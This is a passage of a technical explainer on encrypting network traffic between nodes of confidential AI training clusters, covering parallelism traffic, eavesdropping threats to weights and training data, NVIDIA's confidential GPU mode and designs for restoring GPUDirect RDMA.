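# Encrypting the network between nodes of a confidential AI training cluster

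## What travels between training nodes, and who could read it?

A large AI model trains on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) at once. These sit in many separate servers, or nodes, which exchange data over a fast network throughout the training run. Confidential computing is a family of hardware features that hide a customer's data from whoever owns and operates the machine that processes it. These features were first developed to protect data within a single server. A training job that spans hundreds of servers also needs protection on the cables and switches between them. The network card is the natural place to provide it, because it can encrypt each packet as it leaves the server. But encryption can slow the network, and training depends so heavily on the network that a loss of bandwidth leaves expensive GPUs waiting.

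### Why training needs a network

Developers split training across many machines because a single machine has too little memory and would take too long. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on training traffic, gives figures for both limits. A model with 100 billion parameters (also called weights, the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about 200 GB at two bytes per parameter, and training often needs four to ten times the model's size once intermediate results are included. NVIDIA's current Rubin GPU has 288 GB. The tutorial also estimates that one mid-range GPU would need more than three years to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model, tiny by today's standards, on a trillion tokens, the word fragments that make up training text.

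Engineers can divide the training work in several ways, and each sends different data over the network. The sizes below come from the tutorial's running example, a model of only 128 million parameters on groups of eight GPUs.

In data parallelism, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the text. From that text it computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter showing which way to adjust that parameter. The GPUs then sum their gradients so that every copy receives the same update. This summing is an all-reduce, the best-known collective operation, which is an exchange among a whole group of GPUs. The gradient is as large as the model, 256 MB in the example, and the GPUs exchange it once per update.

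Sharded data parallelism, also called ZeRO or FSDP, saves memory by having each GPU store only a slice of what it otherwise would. ZeRO-3, the fullest version, slices the weights too. The weights therefore cross the network at every step, because the GPUs must gather the missing slices from one another before the forward pass, which makes predictions, and again before the backward pass, which computes gradients. The GPUs then sum the gradients, and each receives a slice of the result. These three transfers, each the size of the model, replace the two in an ordinary all-reduce, so traffic rises to about 1.5 times the usual volume.

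Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a run of consecutive layers. Each stage passes its activations, the arrays of numbers the model has computed from the text so far, to the next stage. In the example, 50 MB of activations go forward across each boundary for every batch of text, and 50 MB of gradients come back. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside a layer and requires four all-reduces of activations per layer, one every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass, so engineers usually keep that traffic inside a node. *RAPID-LLM* (2025), a study of training performance, also covers context parallelism, in which groups of GPUs take different stretches of a long text and exchange the vectors the model uses to relate tokens to each other.

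Mixture-of-experts models also send token vectors between GPUs. Their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, on different GPUs, and a small router picks one or a few of them for each token. The token's vector travels to each chosen expert and back. If each token goes to one expert and the tokens are spread evenly, each GPU in the example sends about 44 MB in every such exchange, four times per layer.

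Large runs combine several of these methods. The resulting traffic comes in bursts close to the link's full speed, separated by quiet periods while the GPUs compute.

### The path of one gradient

Suppose the eight GPUs of the data-parallel example sit in eight different nodes. For a large tensor (an array of numbers, such as this gradient) the communication library, usually NVIDIA's NCCL, tends to arrange the GPUs in a ring and cut the 256 MB into eight chunks of 32 MB. Each GPU sends one chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After seven rounds every GPU holds one fully summed chunk, and seven more rounds carry the finished chunks around the ring. With p GPUs and a tensor of M bytes, each GPU sends

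2 × (p − 1)/p × M

bytes, which comes to 448 MB here and never exceeds twice the tensor's size, however many GPUs join.

A chunk's first hop starts in GPU memory. Traditional networking would copy the data into CPU memory and pass it through the operating system, which takes a lot of CPU work. Training clusters instead use remote direct memory access (RDMA). The network card reads the data directly from memory, and the card at the far end writes it straight to its destination, without either CPU handling it. GPUDirect RDMA extends this to GPU memory, so the chunk goes from the GPU to the card over PCIe, the server's internal connection between its components, without passing through CPU memory.

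The card cuts the chunk into nearly 8,000 packets of up to 4 KB and gives each a header. Two kinds of network can carry them. InfiniBand is built around RDMA and has its own cards, links and switches. RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet) carries RDMA messages over Ethernet. Its second version wraps them in UDP/IP, which uses internet addressing, so routers can forward them between parts of a data centre. NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 card supports both InfiniBand and RoCE, according to its manual. One or more switches read the headers and forward each packet towards its destination. The receiving card writes the data into the second GPU's memory, that GPU adds its own numbers, and the next hop begins.

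Many servers also contain a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor cores and operating system. According to Kyle Aubrey, a director of technical marketing at NVIDIA, ConnectX-9 cards (which NVIDIA calls SuperNICs) carry the traffic between GPUs in the company's Rubin racks, while the BlueField-4 DPU runs storage, security and management services separately from the main processors.

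Unless someone turns on encryption, each packet carries its piece of the gradient in readable form. Avesani and colleagues report that standard packet-inspection tools can often capture RoCE traffic. They used one such tool, tcpdump, to find the timing of gradient-exchange bursts on their own small cluster, but tools of this kind can also store the packets' contents.

Encryption has to keep up with very fast links. In NVIDIA's Hopper generation of GPUs, a network port ran at 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s). For Rubin, Aubrey gives 1.6 terabits per second (Tb/s) per GPU, which *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a technical blog post, breaks down into two 800 Gb/s links, over either InfiniBand or Ethernet. At full speed, the 448 MB in the example would take 9 milliseconds over the Hopper port and a little over 2 milliseconds over Rubin's two links. NVIDIA's product page lists a slightly higher figure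 for Rubin, 0.45 terabytes per second (TB/s) in both directions combined, or 1.8 Tb/s each way. The extra 0.2 Tb/s would match each GPU's share of one 800 Gb/s BlueField-4 split among the four GPUs in a tray, though NVIDIA does not break the number down.

Links inside a rack are faster still. NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs, provides 900 gigabytes per second per GPU in Hopper and 1,800 in the next generation, Blackwell, counting both directions. For Rubin, which follows Blackwell, NVIDIA gives a preliminary figure of 3,600, but the product page for the rack now on sale lists 3,000. The lower figure is equivalent to 12 Tb/s each way, more than seven times what the same GPU can send out of the rack over its ConnectX-9 links. Hopper's NVLink typically joined the eight GPUs of one server. In the largest Blackwell and Rubin systems, NVLink joins all 72 GPUs in a rack, and the slower InfiniBand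 or Ethernet network, called the scale-out fabric, connects the racks.

### What an eavesdropper could reconstruct

An eavesdropper could steal the weights just by recording unencrypted traffic. Under ZeRO-3, every GPU receives all the slices it lacks. In a ring, those slices all arrive over that GPU's own link, and its own slice leaves over the same link in the other direction. Recording both directions for a single training step would therefore capture everything the group shares. The same method would work on real clusters, but it would take more taps, because nodes have several network cards and pipeline and tensor parallelism split the model across separate groups.

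Ordinary data parallelism sends only gradients between nodes, but an attacker who intercepts them can try to recover the training text. This method, called gradient inversion, searches for text whose gradient on the same model matches the intercepted one. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) makes the usual assumptions that the attacker can intercept the traffic and already knows the model's architecture and parameters. The parameters are hard to obtain for an attacker who can only tap the cable, unless the weights cross it too. They are fairly easy to obtain if the run starts from a published model.

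Summing gradients over many examples makes each example harder to recover, so large batches have long served as a rough privacy measure. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) tested how much protection this gives in federated learning, where separate institutions train a shared model and send only gradients to a central server. The server was the attacker. The attack first narrows the vocabulary to tokens that fit the gradient of the model's first layer, then builds candidate sentences from them, and finally picks the few whose own gradients best add up to the observed one. On film reviews in batches of 16, with the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the reconstructions scored 76 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the true text. The best earlier method scored 32. The attack still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128.

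Those batches are small. With inputs cut to 512 tokens, a batch of 128 contains at most 65,536 tokens, while even GPT-3, a model from 2020, trained on batches of about 3.2 million, roughly fifty times as many. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that an eavesdropper could read a frontier model's pretraining data out of its gradients. Fine-tuning on a small collection of confidential documents is much closer to the tested conditions. An eavesdropper inside a cluster also has one advantage over the server in the experiment, because on the first hop of a ring the rest of the cluster has not yet added its gradients. A chunk at that point contains only the sender's own gradient, or one node's if the GPUs in a node add theirs up first. However, a chunk is only part of the tensor and may lack the layers that the attack needs.

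Activations are closer to the training text than gradients are, because they haven't been summed over examples. *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (2025) presents an attack by one malicious stage in a training pipeline. The attacker trains a generative model on a stand-in dataset to turn activations back into text, then feeds it the victim's activations. A tap between two pipeline stages would capture the same kind of tensor, as would a tap on mixture-of-experts traffic, where each vector belongs to a single token. A similar attack would probably work on that traffic too.

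### Confidential machines and the cipher they use

A virtual machine is a software-defined computer. One physical server can run many of them under a controlling program called the hypervisor, which can normally read all their memory. A confidential virtual machine runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the CPU shields even from the hypervisor and the server's owner. Intel's version of this protection is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

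NVIDIA's GPUs have had a confidential mode since Hopper. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how this mode connects a GPU to a confidential virtual machine. The GPU blocks outside access to its protected memory and encrypts the data it sends out. It cannot access the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange encrypted data through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary shared memory. Newer hardware can avoid the buffer by encrypting the PCIe link itself, if the CPU supports this. Blackwell also encrypts NVLink traffic between GPUs, which Hopper's multi-GPU mode did not.

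A customer also needs to tell a genuine confidential machine from an imitation, and does this through attestation. The hardware produces a signed report of what it is, which firmware it runs and how its owner has configured it. The customer, or a service the customer trusts, compares the report with known good values. In NVIDIA's scheme, the GPU runs no customer program until it has passed attestation.

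Almost all the encryption involved, on the GPU and on the network, uses AES-GCM. It encrypts each message with a secret key, which is 256 bits long on NVIDIA's GPUs, and a nonce, a 96-bit number that must be different for every message under that key. It outputs the encrypted message and a tag, a short checksum that nobody can compute without the key. To detect tampering, the receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ. Because each message has a different nonce, identical messages look unrelated on the wire. If the sender reuses a nonce under the same key, an attacker can work out how the two messages differ and may be able to forge tags. When the nonces run out, both ends need a new key.

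The nonce also helps against replay, in which an attacker records a valid message and resends it later. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that on the link between CPU and GPU, both ends count messages and derive the nonce from the count. By the time a message is repeated, the receiver's count has increased, so the receiver derives a different nonce and the message's tag no longer matches.

### Who might be listening

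Five adversaries matter for a training cluster. The last column of the table assumes that the network cards encrypt traffic end to end with AES-GCM.

| Adversary | Reach | Effect of encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre insider | Cables, switches and servers, perhaps including the small management computer on each motherboard | Hides traffic on the network; does not protect the server itself |
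| Someone with a tapped cable | Every packet on one link; with better equipment, the means to insert packets | Makes copies unreadable and inserted packets detectable |
| Compromised switch | All the traffic it forwards, which it can copy, change, delay or drop | Stops reading and undetected changes; does not stop delays or losses |
| Hostile cloud operator | Hypervisor, switches, DPUs, network settings and possibly the keys | Helps only where the operator controls neither the keys nor the encrypting card |
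| Co-tenant | Its own nodes on a shared network, plus whatever a fault or wrong setting exposes | Makes stray traffic unreadable and forged packets detectable |

Changing data can do as much harm as reading it. RDMA writes to memory without involving the CPU, so a forged packet that the network card accepts alters a tensor directly. An all-reduce then sums the gradients and returns the result to every participant, so one false gradient affects every copy of the model. Training might continue with no visible fault. The authentication tag in AES-GCM lets the receiver detect such a change.

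Some switches need to read the data they carry. NVIDIA's SHARP moves some of the addition in an all-reduce from the GPUs to the switches, and a switch cannot add numbers encrypted with AES-GCM without decrypting them. To get this speed-up, the cluster's operator must either trust the switches with keys or leave the traffic unencrypted.

Encryption cannot stop an operator from cutting a virtual machine's network access or switching off its power, so Nertney and Mandakolathur place denial of service outside the threats that NVIDIA's confidential mode covers. They also exclude sophisticated physical attacks, but include basic ones such as a probe on the PCIe connection.

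Packet sizes, timing and the addresses that switches need also stay visible. The volume of gradients in a data-parallel group is proportional to the number of parameters, so someone who counts encrypted bytes per training step could estimate the model's size. The timing of traffic bursts would hint at how its engineers have divided the work.

A compromised node is harder to defend against because it belongs to the group and holds valid keys. The malicious pipeline stage that turned activations back into text was such a node, so encrypting its connections would not have stopped it. The defence is to give keys only to machines that have passed attestation.

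Encryption in the network card also leaves a gap at each end of the path, because the card must receive the data in readable form before encrypting it for the network. The fast way to move data to the card is GPUDirect RDMA, which NVIDIA has listed as incompatible with its confidential mode.

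## Why does confidential mode switch off the direct path from GPU to network, and what would restore it?

GPUDirect RDMA is fast because an ordinary GPU lets other devices read and write its memory directly. Confidential mode is meant to prevent that access, so gradients have to pass through the CPU, which decrypts and re-encrypts every byte. Two designs could restore a direct path. In one, the network card proves its identity, encrypts its connection to the rest of the server and joins the protected part of the machine. In the other, the GPU encrypts the data before the network card reads it, so the card doesn't have to be trusted.

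### How the GPU keeps a network card out

Without confidential mode, a GPU makes its memory available as a range of addresses on PCIe. The driver passes the addresses of a gradient chunk to the network card, the card sends read requests for them, and the GPU replies with the unencrypted data.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the H100, a Hopper GPU, behaves in confidential mode, though some of its account is inference. NVIDIA has not published a full specification, so the team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to trace their activity, intercepted calls made by the closed-source software, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

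When the GPU starts, a security processor on the chip checks NVIDIA's signatures on the firmware. A second security processor appears to set up the Compute Protected Region, an area of GPU memory reserved for protected work, and to switch the GPU into confidential mode. Changing the mode requires a reset. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025), a reset also scrubs the GPU, so an operator cannot turn the protection off and then read data a customer left behind.

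Next, the GPU's firmware and the driver inside the confidential virtual machine agree on a master secret. From it they derive separate session keys for different kinds of traffic, such as commands and memory transfers. A firewall in the GPU then blocks outside access to protected memory and many control registers.

The firewall cannot safely make an exception for the network card. A PCIe request carries the sender's device number, but a malicious device can forge it. The GPU's reply would also have to cross PCIe, where a probe could read it unless it was encrypted, and the card could not decrypt it because only the GPU and the virtual machine hold the session keys. The operator also usually controls the card's firmware and settings, so data that reached the right card might still reach the operator.

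NVIDIA's software enforces the same boundary. A program can normally share a block of GPU memory by passing another program or driver a handle, a reference to that block. In confidential mode, NVIDIA does not allow these handles to leave the trusted part of the machine.

### The detour through the CPU

The network card cannot reach the virtual machine's private memory either. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP let a device access only the memory pages that the virtual machine has marked as shared. Gu and colleagues describe the usual workaround for network cards. Software encrypts the data in private memory, for example with TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, and then copies the result to a shared buffer that the card can read.

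A 32 MB gradient chunk on its way to another node therefore takes these steps:

1. The GPU's copy engine, a circuit that moves data in and out of the GPU, encrypts the chunk and writes it to a bounce buffer in shared CPU memory.
2. Software in the confidential virtual machine checks the tag and decrypts the chunk into private memory.
3. The same software encrypts the chunk again, this time with a key that it shares with the receiving node, and places the result in a second shared buffer.
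4. The network card reads the second buffer and sends the packets.
5. The receiving node carries out the same steps in reverse, until the chunk is in the second GPU's protected memory.

Each hop involves six rounds of encryption or decryption, and CPUs perform four of them. A network card that encrypts at full speed would not remove this work by itself. If the software skipped step 3 and left encryption to the card, the chunk would sit unencrypted in shared memory, where the hypervisor could copy it.

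At full network speed, this would take roughly 160 CPU cores in a server with eight Hopper GPUs, if one core can encrypt or decrypt 10 GB/s. Each GPU has a 400 Gb/s port, which carries 50 GB/s in each direction. The CPUs would process every outgoing and incoming byte twice, which makes 200 GB/s per GPU, or 1.6 TB/s for the server. Gu and colleagues ran their tests on a server with 168 cores in total, and training also needs CPU cores to prepare data and manage the GPUs. Rubin's links are four times as fast, so running them at full speed would quadruple the encryption work per GPU.

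NVIDIA advises customers to use version 3.5.0 or later of the OpenSSL encryption library, which uses newer CPU instructions to encrypt faster. It says systems with bounce buffers benefit most. But encryption would have to be several times faster to free most of those cores.

Long runs pose a further problem in Protected PCIe, the Hopper mode that gives eight GPUs to one virtual machine. The driver cannot change the encryption keys in this mode while the virtual machine is running. Each copy engine has a limited supply of nonces, and transfers fail when the supply runs out. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA (2025) told users to restart the virtual machine to get new keys, which would interrupt a training run.

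### What NVIDIA has published about GPUDirect RDMA

Those release notes accompany NVIDIA's R580 driver and cover confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. They list GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with confidential computing, separately from the features that NVIDIA does not support yet but might enable later. NVIDIA gives no reason, but the placement suggests that the obstacle was the design of confidential mode and not just unfinished software. In the eight-GPU Hopper mode, the notes also rule out direct GPU-to-GPU transfers over PCIe, so GPUs can exchange data directly only over NVLink.

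NVIDIA repeated the restriction in its operations guide, first released in November 2025. The guide includes GPUDirect RDMA in a single list of unsupported features and doesn't indicate which ones might return.

NVIDIA has since extended confidential computing to more GPUs at once, mostly by protecting the links between them. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* explains that Blackwell has dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed. A user later confirmed there that encrypted NVLink worked on eight-GPU B200 servers with the R590 driver. NVIDIA's developer blog also lists confidential computing across up to eight GPUs for its B200 and B300 servers.

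The newer documents do not lift the restriction on the network path. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 1.0.0 of its Confidential Containers design, a tested recipe for running AI software in confidential virtual machines, add multi-GPU support for the B200. When a machine uses several GPUs this way, all of them must be assigned to a single virtual machine. A draft of the *Release Notes* for version 1.1.0 adds the B300. Neither set of notes mentions RDMA. The design's configuration template, NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, lists only HTTPS web traffic in its network entry. HTTPS is enough for the server the template describes, which answers users' questions, but not for training across nodes.

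The R595 driver family is newer still. NVIDIA's *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)* (2026), dated 28 April, contains general driver notes but no counterpart to the trusted-computing notes for R580.

NVIDIA has not confirmed that the direct path works in Blackwell's confidential mode. Superuser, a publication about open-source cloud infrastructure, describes Blackwell's confidential computing as scaling out to jobs on several nodes, but those jobs could be using the slow path through the CPU.

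The same caution applies to Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA's current rack of 72 GPUs. VentureBeat reported that the rack encrypts "every bus" across its GPUs, 36 CPUs and NVLink network. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, a product page current in early December 2026, describes a single security domain that contains the GPUs, the CPUs and the connections among them. The connections it names are NVLink and NVLink-C2C, a short link between a CPU and its GPUs. The page does not mention GPUDirect RDMA, network cards or the InfiniBand or Ethernet network between racks.

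Protection for a whole rack is still useful for smaller training jobs. At 288 GB per GPU, the rack has about 20.7 TB of GPU memory. The range that Avesani and colleagues give implies that training takes roughly 0.8 to 2 TB for a 100-billion-parameter model and 8 to 20 TB for a trillion-parameter model. A customer could therefore fine-tune a fairly large model without sending gradients outside the protected rack. But a large pretraining run needs thousands of GPUs, so its traffic must cross the network between racks.

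On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal and extended confidential computing to its Grace Blackwell NVL72 rack and to eight-GPU Rubin servers. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Confidential Bare Metal as a way for AI developers to run sensitive work on dedicated servers owned by someone else while managing the software themselves. The report does not cover traffic between nodes. Giving the customer control of the server's software would remove one adversary, the operator's hypervisor, but the PCIe connections and network cables would still need protection.

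As of early December 2026, no public NVIDIA document appears to confirm that GPUDirect RDMA works in confidential mode on any generation of GPU, including Rubin. NVIDIA last addressed this explicitly in November 2025, when it said that GPUDirect RDMA does not work in that mode.

### Letting the card into the trusted part of the machine

The trusted-card design relies on three standards. SPDM lets a device prove what it is and agree on keys. IDE encrypts PCIe traffic. TDISP governs how a device joins a confidential virtual machine and what happens if someone changes its settings afterwards. The industry group DMTF maintains SPDM, and PCI-SIG, the group behind PCIe, maintains IDE and TDISP.

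Under SPDM, the card holds a private key and a chain of certificates that leads back to its manufacturer. A verifier on the CPU side sends the card a random number. The card signs the number together with measurements, which are hashes (short digital fingerprints) of its firmware and settings. Because the number is new each time, an attacker cannot reuse an old response. The two sides then perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which gives both the same secret without sending it over the connection.

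NVIDIA's GPUs already use SPDM to establish keys with the driver. NVIDIA's networking documentation also describes a public service, NVIDIA Device Identity Services, that supplies certificates for attestation. These certificates would let a customer check that a card is genuine, but they do not encrypt the card's PCIe connection or give it access to protected memory.

Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) provides the encrypted connection. The verifier uses the SPDM session to deliver AES-GCM keys to the card, and installs matching keys in the CPU's root port, where the card's PCIe connection enters the CPU. Circuits at both ends then encrypt the contents of every PCIe packet and add a tag, using counters as nonces. Requests and replies have separate keys and counters because PCIe allows some kinds of packet to overtake others.

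PCIe servers often have switches between the CPU and its devices. IDE can protect each link separately, but then every switch decrypts the data before encrypting it for the next link. IDE can also protect a stream from end to end, so that each switch reads only the packet headers, which it needs for routing, and passes the encrypted contents through. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that any switch between a CPU and a GPU should support this pass-through if the GPU is to use TDISP.

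TDISP, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol, completes the admission. It applies to an interface, which can be a whole device or one of several virtual devices that a single card presents. The process has these steps:

1. The hypervisor configures the interface and assigns it to a virtual machine, as it would in an ordinary server.
2. A trusted manager on the CPU sends a command that locks the configuration.
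3. The card reports the locked settings, including the memory addresses through which software will control it.
4. The virtual machine checks this report and the card's attestation. If it accepts both, the trusted manager tells the card to start.
5. The card can now read and write the virtual machine's private memory. If anyone changes a locked setting, the interface moves to an error state and must stop exposing confidential data.

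The hypervisor still assigns hardware, but it can no longer change an assignment unnoticed after the virtual machine has accepted it.

Intel and AMD each provide the CPU side of this scheme. In Intel's TDX Connect, the trusted manager is the TDX module, Intel-signed software that runs in a protected CPU mode and already manages confidential virtual machines. In AMD's SEV-TIO, it is firmware on a separate security processor inside the CPU package. Both also change the IOMMU, the unit that translates and checks the memory addresses devices use. In an ordinary server, the hypervisor controls the IOMMU's tables. For an admitted device, the CPU's trusted components must also make sure that each request goes only to memory belonging to the right virtual machine.

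In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur were not entirely consistent about whether TDISP and IDE were available yet. They present them in one passage as an alternative to bounce buffers for customers with a Blackwell GPU and a compatible CPU, firmware and driver, but describe the method in another as something for the future. The R580 release notes from the same month list only bounce-buffer modes. Gu and colleagues found that trusted input and output was disabled or unavailable on their H100 test server.

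If the CPU admits both the GPU and the network card, the GPU could write a gradient chunk directly into the virtual machine's private memory, and the card could read it from there. The bounce buffers would disappear, and no CPU core would have to encrypt anything. But the data would still pass through CPU memory. In the eight-GPU Hopper example, the server would write and read 400 GB/s of outgoing data and another 400 GB/s of incoming data, for a total of 1.6 TB/s of memory traffic. The two processors in Gu and colleagues' server have a combined memory bandwidth of about 920 GB/s. Processor caches might absorb some of the traffic, but a server like that could not be relied on to feed its network at full speed. Recovering the full benefit of GPUDirect RDMA requires direct traffic between the GPU and the card.

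### Why direct traffic between two devices is harder

A PCIe switch can forward requests directly between a GPU and a network card connected below it. Operators of virtual machines often disable this shortcut with a PCIe feature called Access Control Services (ACS), which can force the switch to send requests up to the CPU. There, the IOMMU checks that a device is not accessing another customer's memory. With the shortcut disabled, every chunk of data has to travel up to the CPU and back down.

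Another feature, Address Translation Services (ATS), can restore the direct path. The network card gets the translated address from the IOMMU in advance, stores it, and marks later requests as already translated. The operator can set the switch to forward these requests directly. They then bypass the IOMMU, so a faulty or malicious card could mark any address as already translated. In a confidential machine, the GPU itself would have to check that each request came from a card assigned to the same virtual machine.

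Encryption is also a problem because, after the CPU has admitted the GPU and the card, each device shares IDE keys with the CPU but not with the other device. The simplest solution is to keep sending traffic through the CPU. The root port on the GPU's side decrypts each packet, the IOMMU checks it, and the root port on the card's side encrypts it again. The data never enters CPU memory, and the customer already trusts the CPU. However, the CPU's internal connections must carry all the training traffic at full speed, and many processors handle traffic between two devices more slowly than traffic to memory.

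The faster solution is a separate encrypted stream between the GPU and the card. The trusted manager would install matching keys in both devices through their SPDM sessions, and TDISP has an optional command to attach such a stream to an admitted interface. Every switch between them would have to pass the encrypted packets through. The GPU's firewall would also need a new rule to accept only requests that arrive on this stream.

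All of this requires the GPU, the network card, the switch, the CPU's trusted software and the hypervisor to support the same optional features. A server that supports TDX Connect or SEV-TIO may therefore still be unable to use GPUDirect RDMA in confidential mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur discuss TDISP and IDE only for the connection between CPU and GPU.

Virtual machines add a further complication because the virtual PCIe layout presented to software may not match the server's real one. Without accurate information about which network card is closest to each GPU, a communication library may use a slow route. Kata Containers, the open-source software that NVIDIA uses for its confidential containers, can reproduce the real layout inside the virtual machine. According to Superuser, this lets drivers turn on the fast paths automatically, and additional records show which network card belongs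 with which GPU. These measures help software find the right path, but they do not make it safe.

### Encrypting on the GPU

The GPU-encryption design avoids most of these problems by giving the network card only encrypted data. The sending GPU encrypts a chunk with a key it shares with the receiving GPU, and writes the encrypted copy to a buffer outside its protected memory. The network card reads that buffer directly and sends it like any other data. The receiving network card writes the packets to a similar buffer on the receiving GPU, which checks the tag, decrypts the chunk into protected memory and adds its own gradient.

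A malicious card could delay or discard the chunk, but it could not read it or change it without detection. The firewall would let the card access only the buffers, so it could not write to other parts of GPU memory. To detect replayed or misdirected chunks, both GPUs would keep a count of messages and include the sender's and receiver's identities in the data that the tag covers.

Some of the hardware for this already exists. NVIDIA's copy engines encrypt every chunk that leaves the GPU, and the bounce buffer holds the encrypted result. But the GPU shares the keys with its own virtual machine and not with the receiving GPU, so the virtual machine has to decrypt the chunk and encrypt it again. If the two GPUs shared a key, the network card could send the encrypted chunk from the bounce buffer unchanged. The data would still pass through CPU memory, but the CPU would do no encryption work.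 This would also be easier to introduce than a direct path, because the GPU would not have to give the card access to any of its memory.

NVIDIA would have to change its software to permit either version. The published restriction covers all use of GPUDirect RDMA, even with buffers that contain only encrypted data.

If the copy engines could not encrypt the traffic, the GPU's general-purpose processors would have to. They have no special instructions for AES, so programs often implement the cipher with precomputed tables. With a 256-bit key, each 16-byte block takes 14 rounds of 16 table lookups, or 224 lookups. In the eight-GPU all-reduce from the earlier example, each GPU sends 448 MB and receives 448 MB, which is 56 million blocks and about 12.5 billion lookups. An H100 can perform at most about 7 trillion lookups per second in its fast on-chip memory, so these would occupy the whole GPU's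 lookup capacity for at least 1.8 milliseconds. The transfer takes 9 milliseconds on a 400 Gb/s port, so encryption would use at least a fifth of that capacity during the transfer, and computing the tags would add to this.

This estimate assumes one way of writing the cipher. A different method could be faster, but real programs rarely reach the hardware's limit. The share would also rise if network links sped up more quickly than the GPU's general-purpose processors. How much encryption would slow training depends on whether the GPU has other work to do. During a backward pass, it usually computes the next gradients while it sends the previous ones, so encryption would compete with that computation.

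Memory is a smaller concern. The GPU would have to read each outgoing chunk and write an encrypted copy, then do the reverse for incoming chunks. In the example, this adds about 1.8 GB of memory traffic, which takes an H100 roughly half a millisecond at its peak of 3.35 TB/s. Buffers for two 32 MB chunks in each direction would take 128 MB, less than 0.2% of the GPU's 80 GB. Programmers could reduce the extra traffic by combining encryption with the addition step, because the all-reduce already loads each chunk to add to it.

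Nonces need more care because a GPU runs thousands of threads at once and may send data over many connections. To keep two threads from using the same nonce with the same key, each connection would need its own range of nonces and a way to change keys before the range ran out. The R580 notes show that key changes were already a weak point on the path between GPU and CPU.

Dedicated circuits could take over most of the encryption work from the GPU's processors. Blackwell's NVLink encryption handles up to 7.2 Tb/s in each direction, several times the speed of its network links, so building fast enough circuits is clearly possible. But those circuits serve NVLink, not the PCIe path to the network card. Some other AI chips have built-in encryption for PCIe traffic. Gu and colleagues cite work by Vaswani and colleagues (2023) on Graphcore's IPU processor, which encrypts code and data on the chip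 so that the host computer never has them in readable form. NVIDIA would have to make a similar change to its own hardware, because outside researchers cannot modify its GPUs.

### What the customer has to trust

The two designs differ most in their trusted computing base, all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Both rely on the GPU, the CPU and the confidential virtual machine.

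| Component | Trusted-card design | GPU-encryption design |
|---|---|---|
| Network card and its firmware | Trusted with readable data and network keys | Untrusted |
| PCIe switch | Untrusted if it passes encrypted streams through | Untrusted |
| CPU's trusted manager and IOMMU | Must also admit the card and control its access | No new role |
| GPU | Must admit the right card and reject all other devices | Must encrypt network data and manage nonces |
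| Network keys | In the card | In the GPU |
| Main performance cost | Little, if GPU and card can communicate directly | GPU time, unless dedicated circuits do the encryption |

The trusted-card design adds a lot to this trusted base. In a cluster of a thousand nodes with eight cards each, the customer would have to trust the hardware and firmware of 8,000 cards. A single compromised card could do serious damage because, under ZeRO-3, it may handle most of the weights its group shares. If the card is a DPU, its operating system and management software may also become part of the trusted base, depending on how well the hardware separates them from the training traffic.

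In an all-NVIDIA cluster, the customer already trusts the maker of the network card, because NVIDIA also makes the GPU. But the card runs separate firmware, which has to process packets from a network that an attacker may control. Attestation can show that the card is running the firmware NVIDIA signed, but not that the firmware has no flaws.

The GPU-encryption design adds much less, mainly the encryption code and key-management software. It also protects against an operator who controls the network card, which the trusted-card design can do only if attestation detects the interference. It would not protect against an attacker who broke into the confidential virtual machine. Gu and colleagues point out that the virtual machine has full control over the GPU's configuration, so such an attacker can undermine the GPU's protection too. They cite a series of recently discovered flaws in SEV-SNP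 and TDX that manufacturers have had to fix with firmware and microcode updates.

The trusted-card design is better suited to full-speed training on existing hardware, because network cards already contain encryption circuits, which leaves the GPU free for training. The GPU-encryption design would become more attractive if a future GPU could encrypt its PCIe traffic for a GPU in another node without using its general-purpose processors. Until then, the strength of the protection between nodes would depend largely on the card and the network protocol it uses to encrypt the data it reads.

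## What do MACsec, IPsec, PSP and Ultra Ethernet security each protect?

Four protocols can encrypt training traffic on Ethernet. All of them can use AES-GCM, so they differ more in where along the path they encrypt data than in cipher strength. MACsec protects each cable separately, so every switch along the path handles the data unencrypted. IPsec, PSP and the security layer of Ultra Ethernet protect the data from one network card to another. With full-size packets, each protocol uses roughly 1% of bandwidth. The protocols also handle replayed packets differently, which matters because newer training networks deliver packets out of order.

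### One packet before encryption

A RoCE version 2 packet from the middle of a gradient chunk starts with a 14-byte Ethernet header, which holds the hardware addresses of the two devices on the current cable. A 20-byte IPv4 header follows, with the addresses of the sending and receiving cards, and then an 8-byte UDP header. RoCE's own 12-byte header is next and holds a connection number and a packet sequence number. The packet ends with 4,096 bytes of gradient data, a 4-byte RoCE checksum and a 4-byte Ethernet checksum.

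That makes 4,158 bytes. Ethernet also requires a preamble and a gap between packets, which together add the equivalent of 20 bytes, so the packet uses 4,178 bytes of link capacity.

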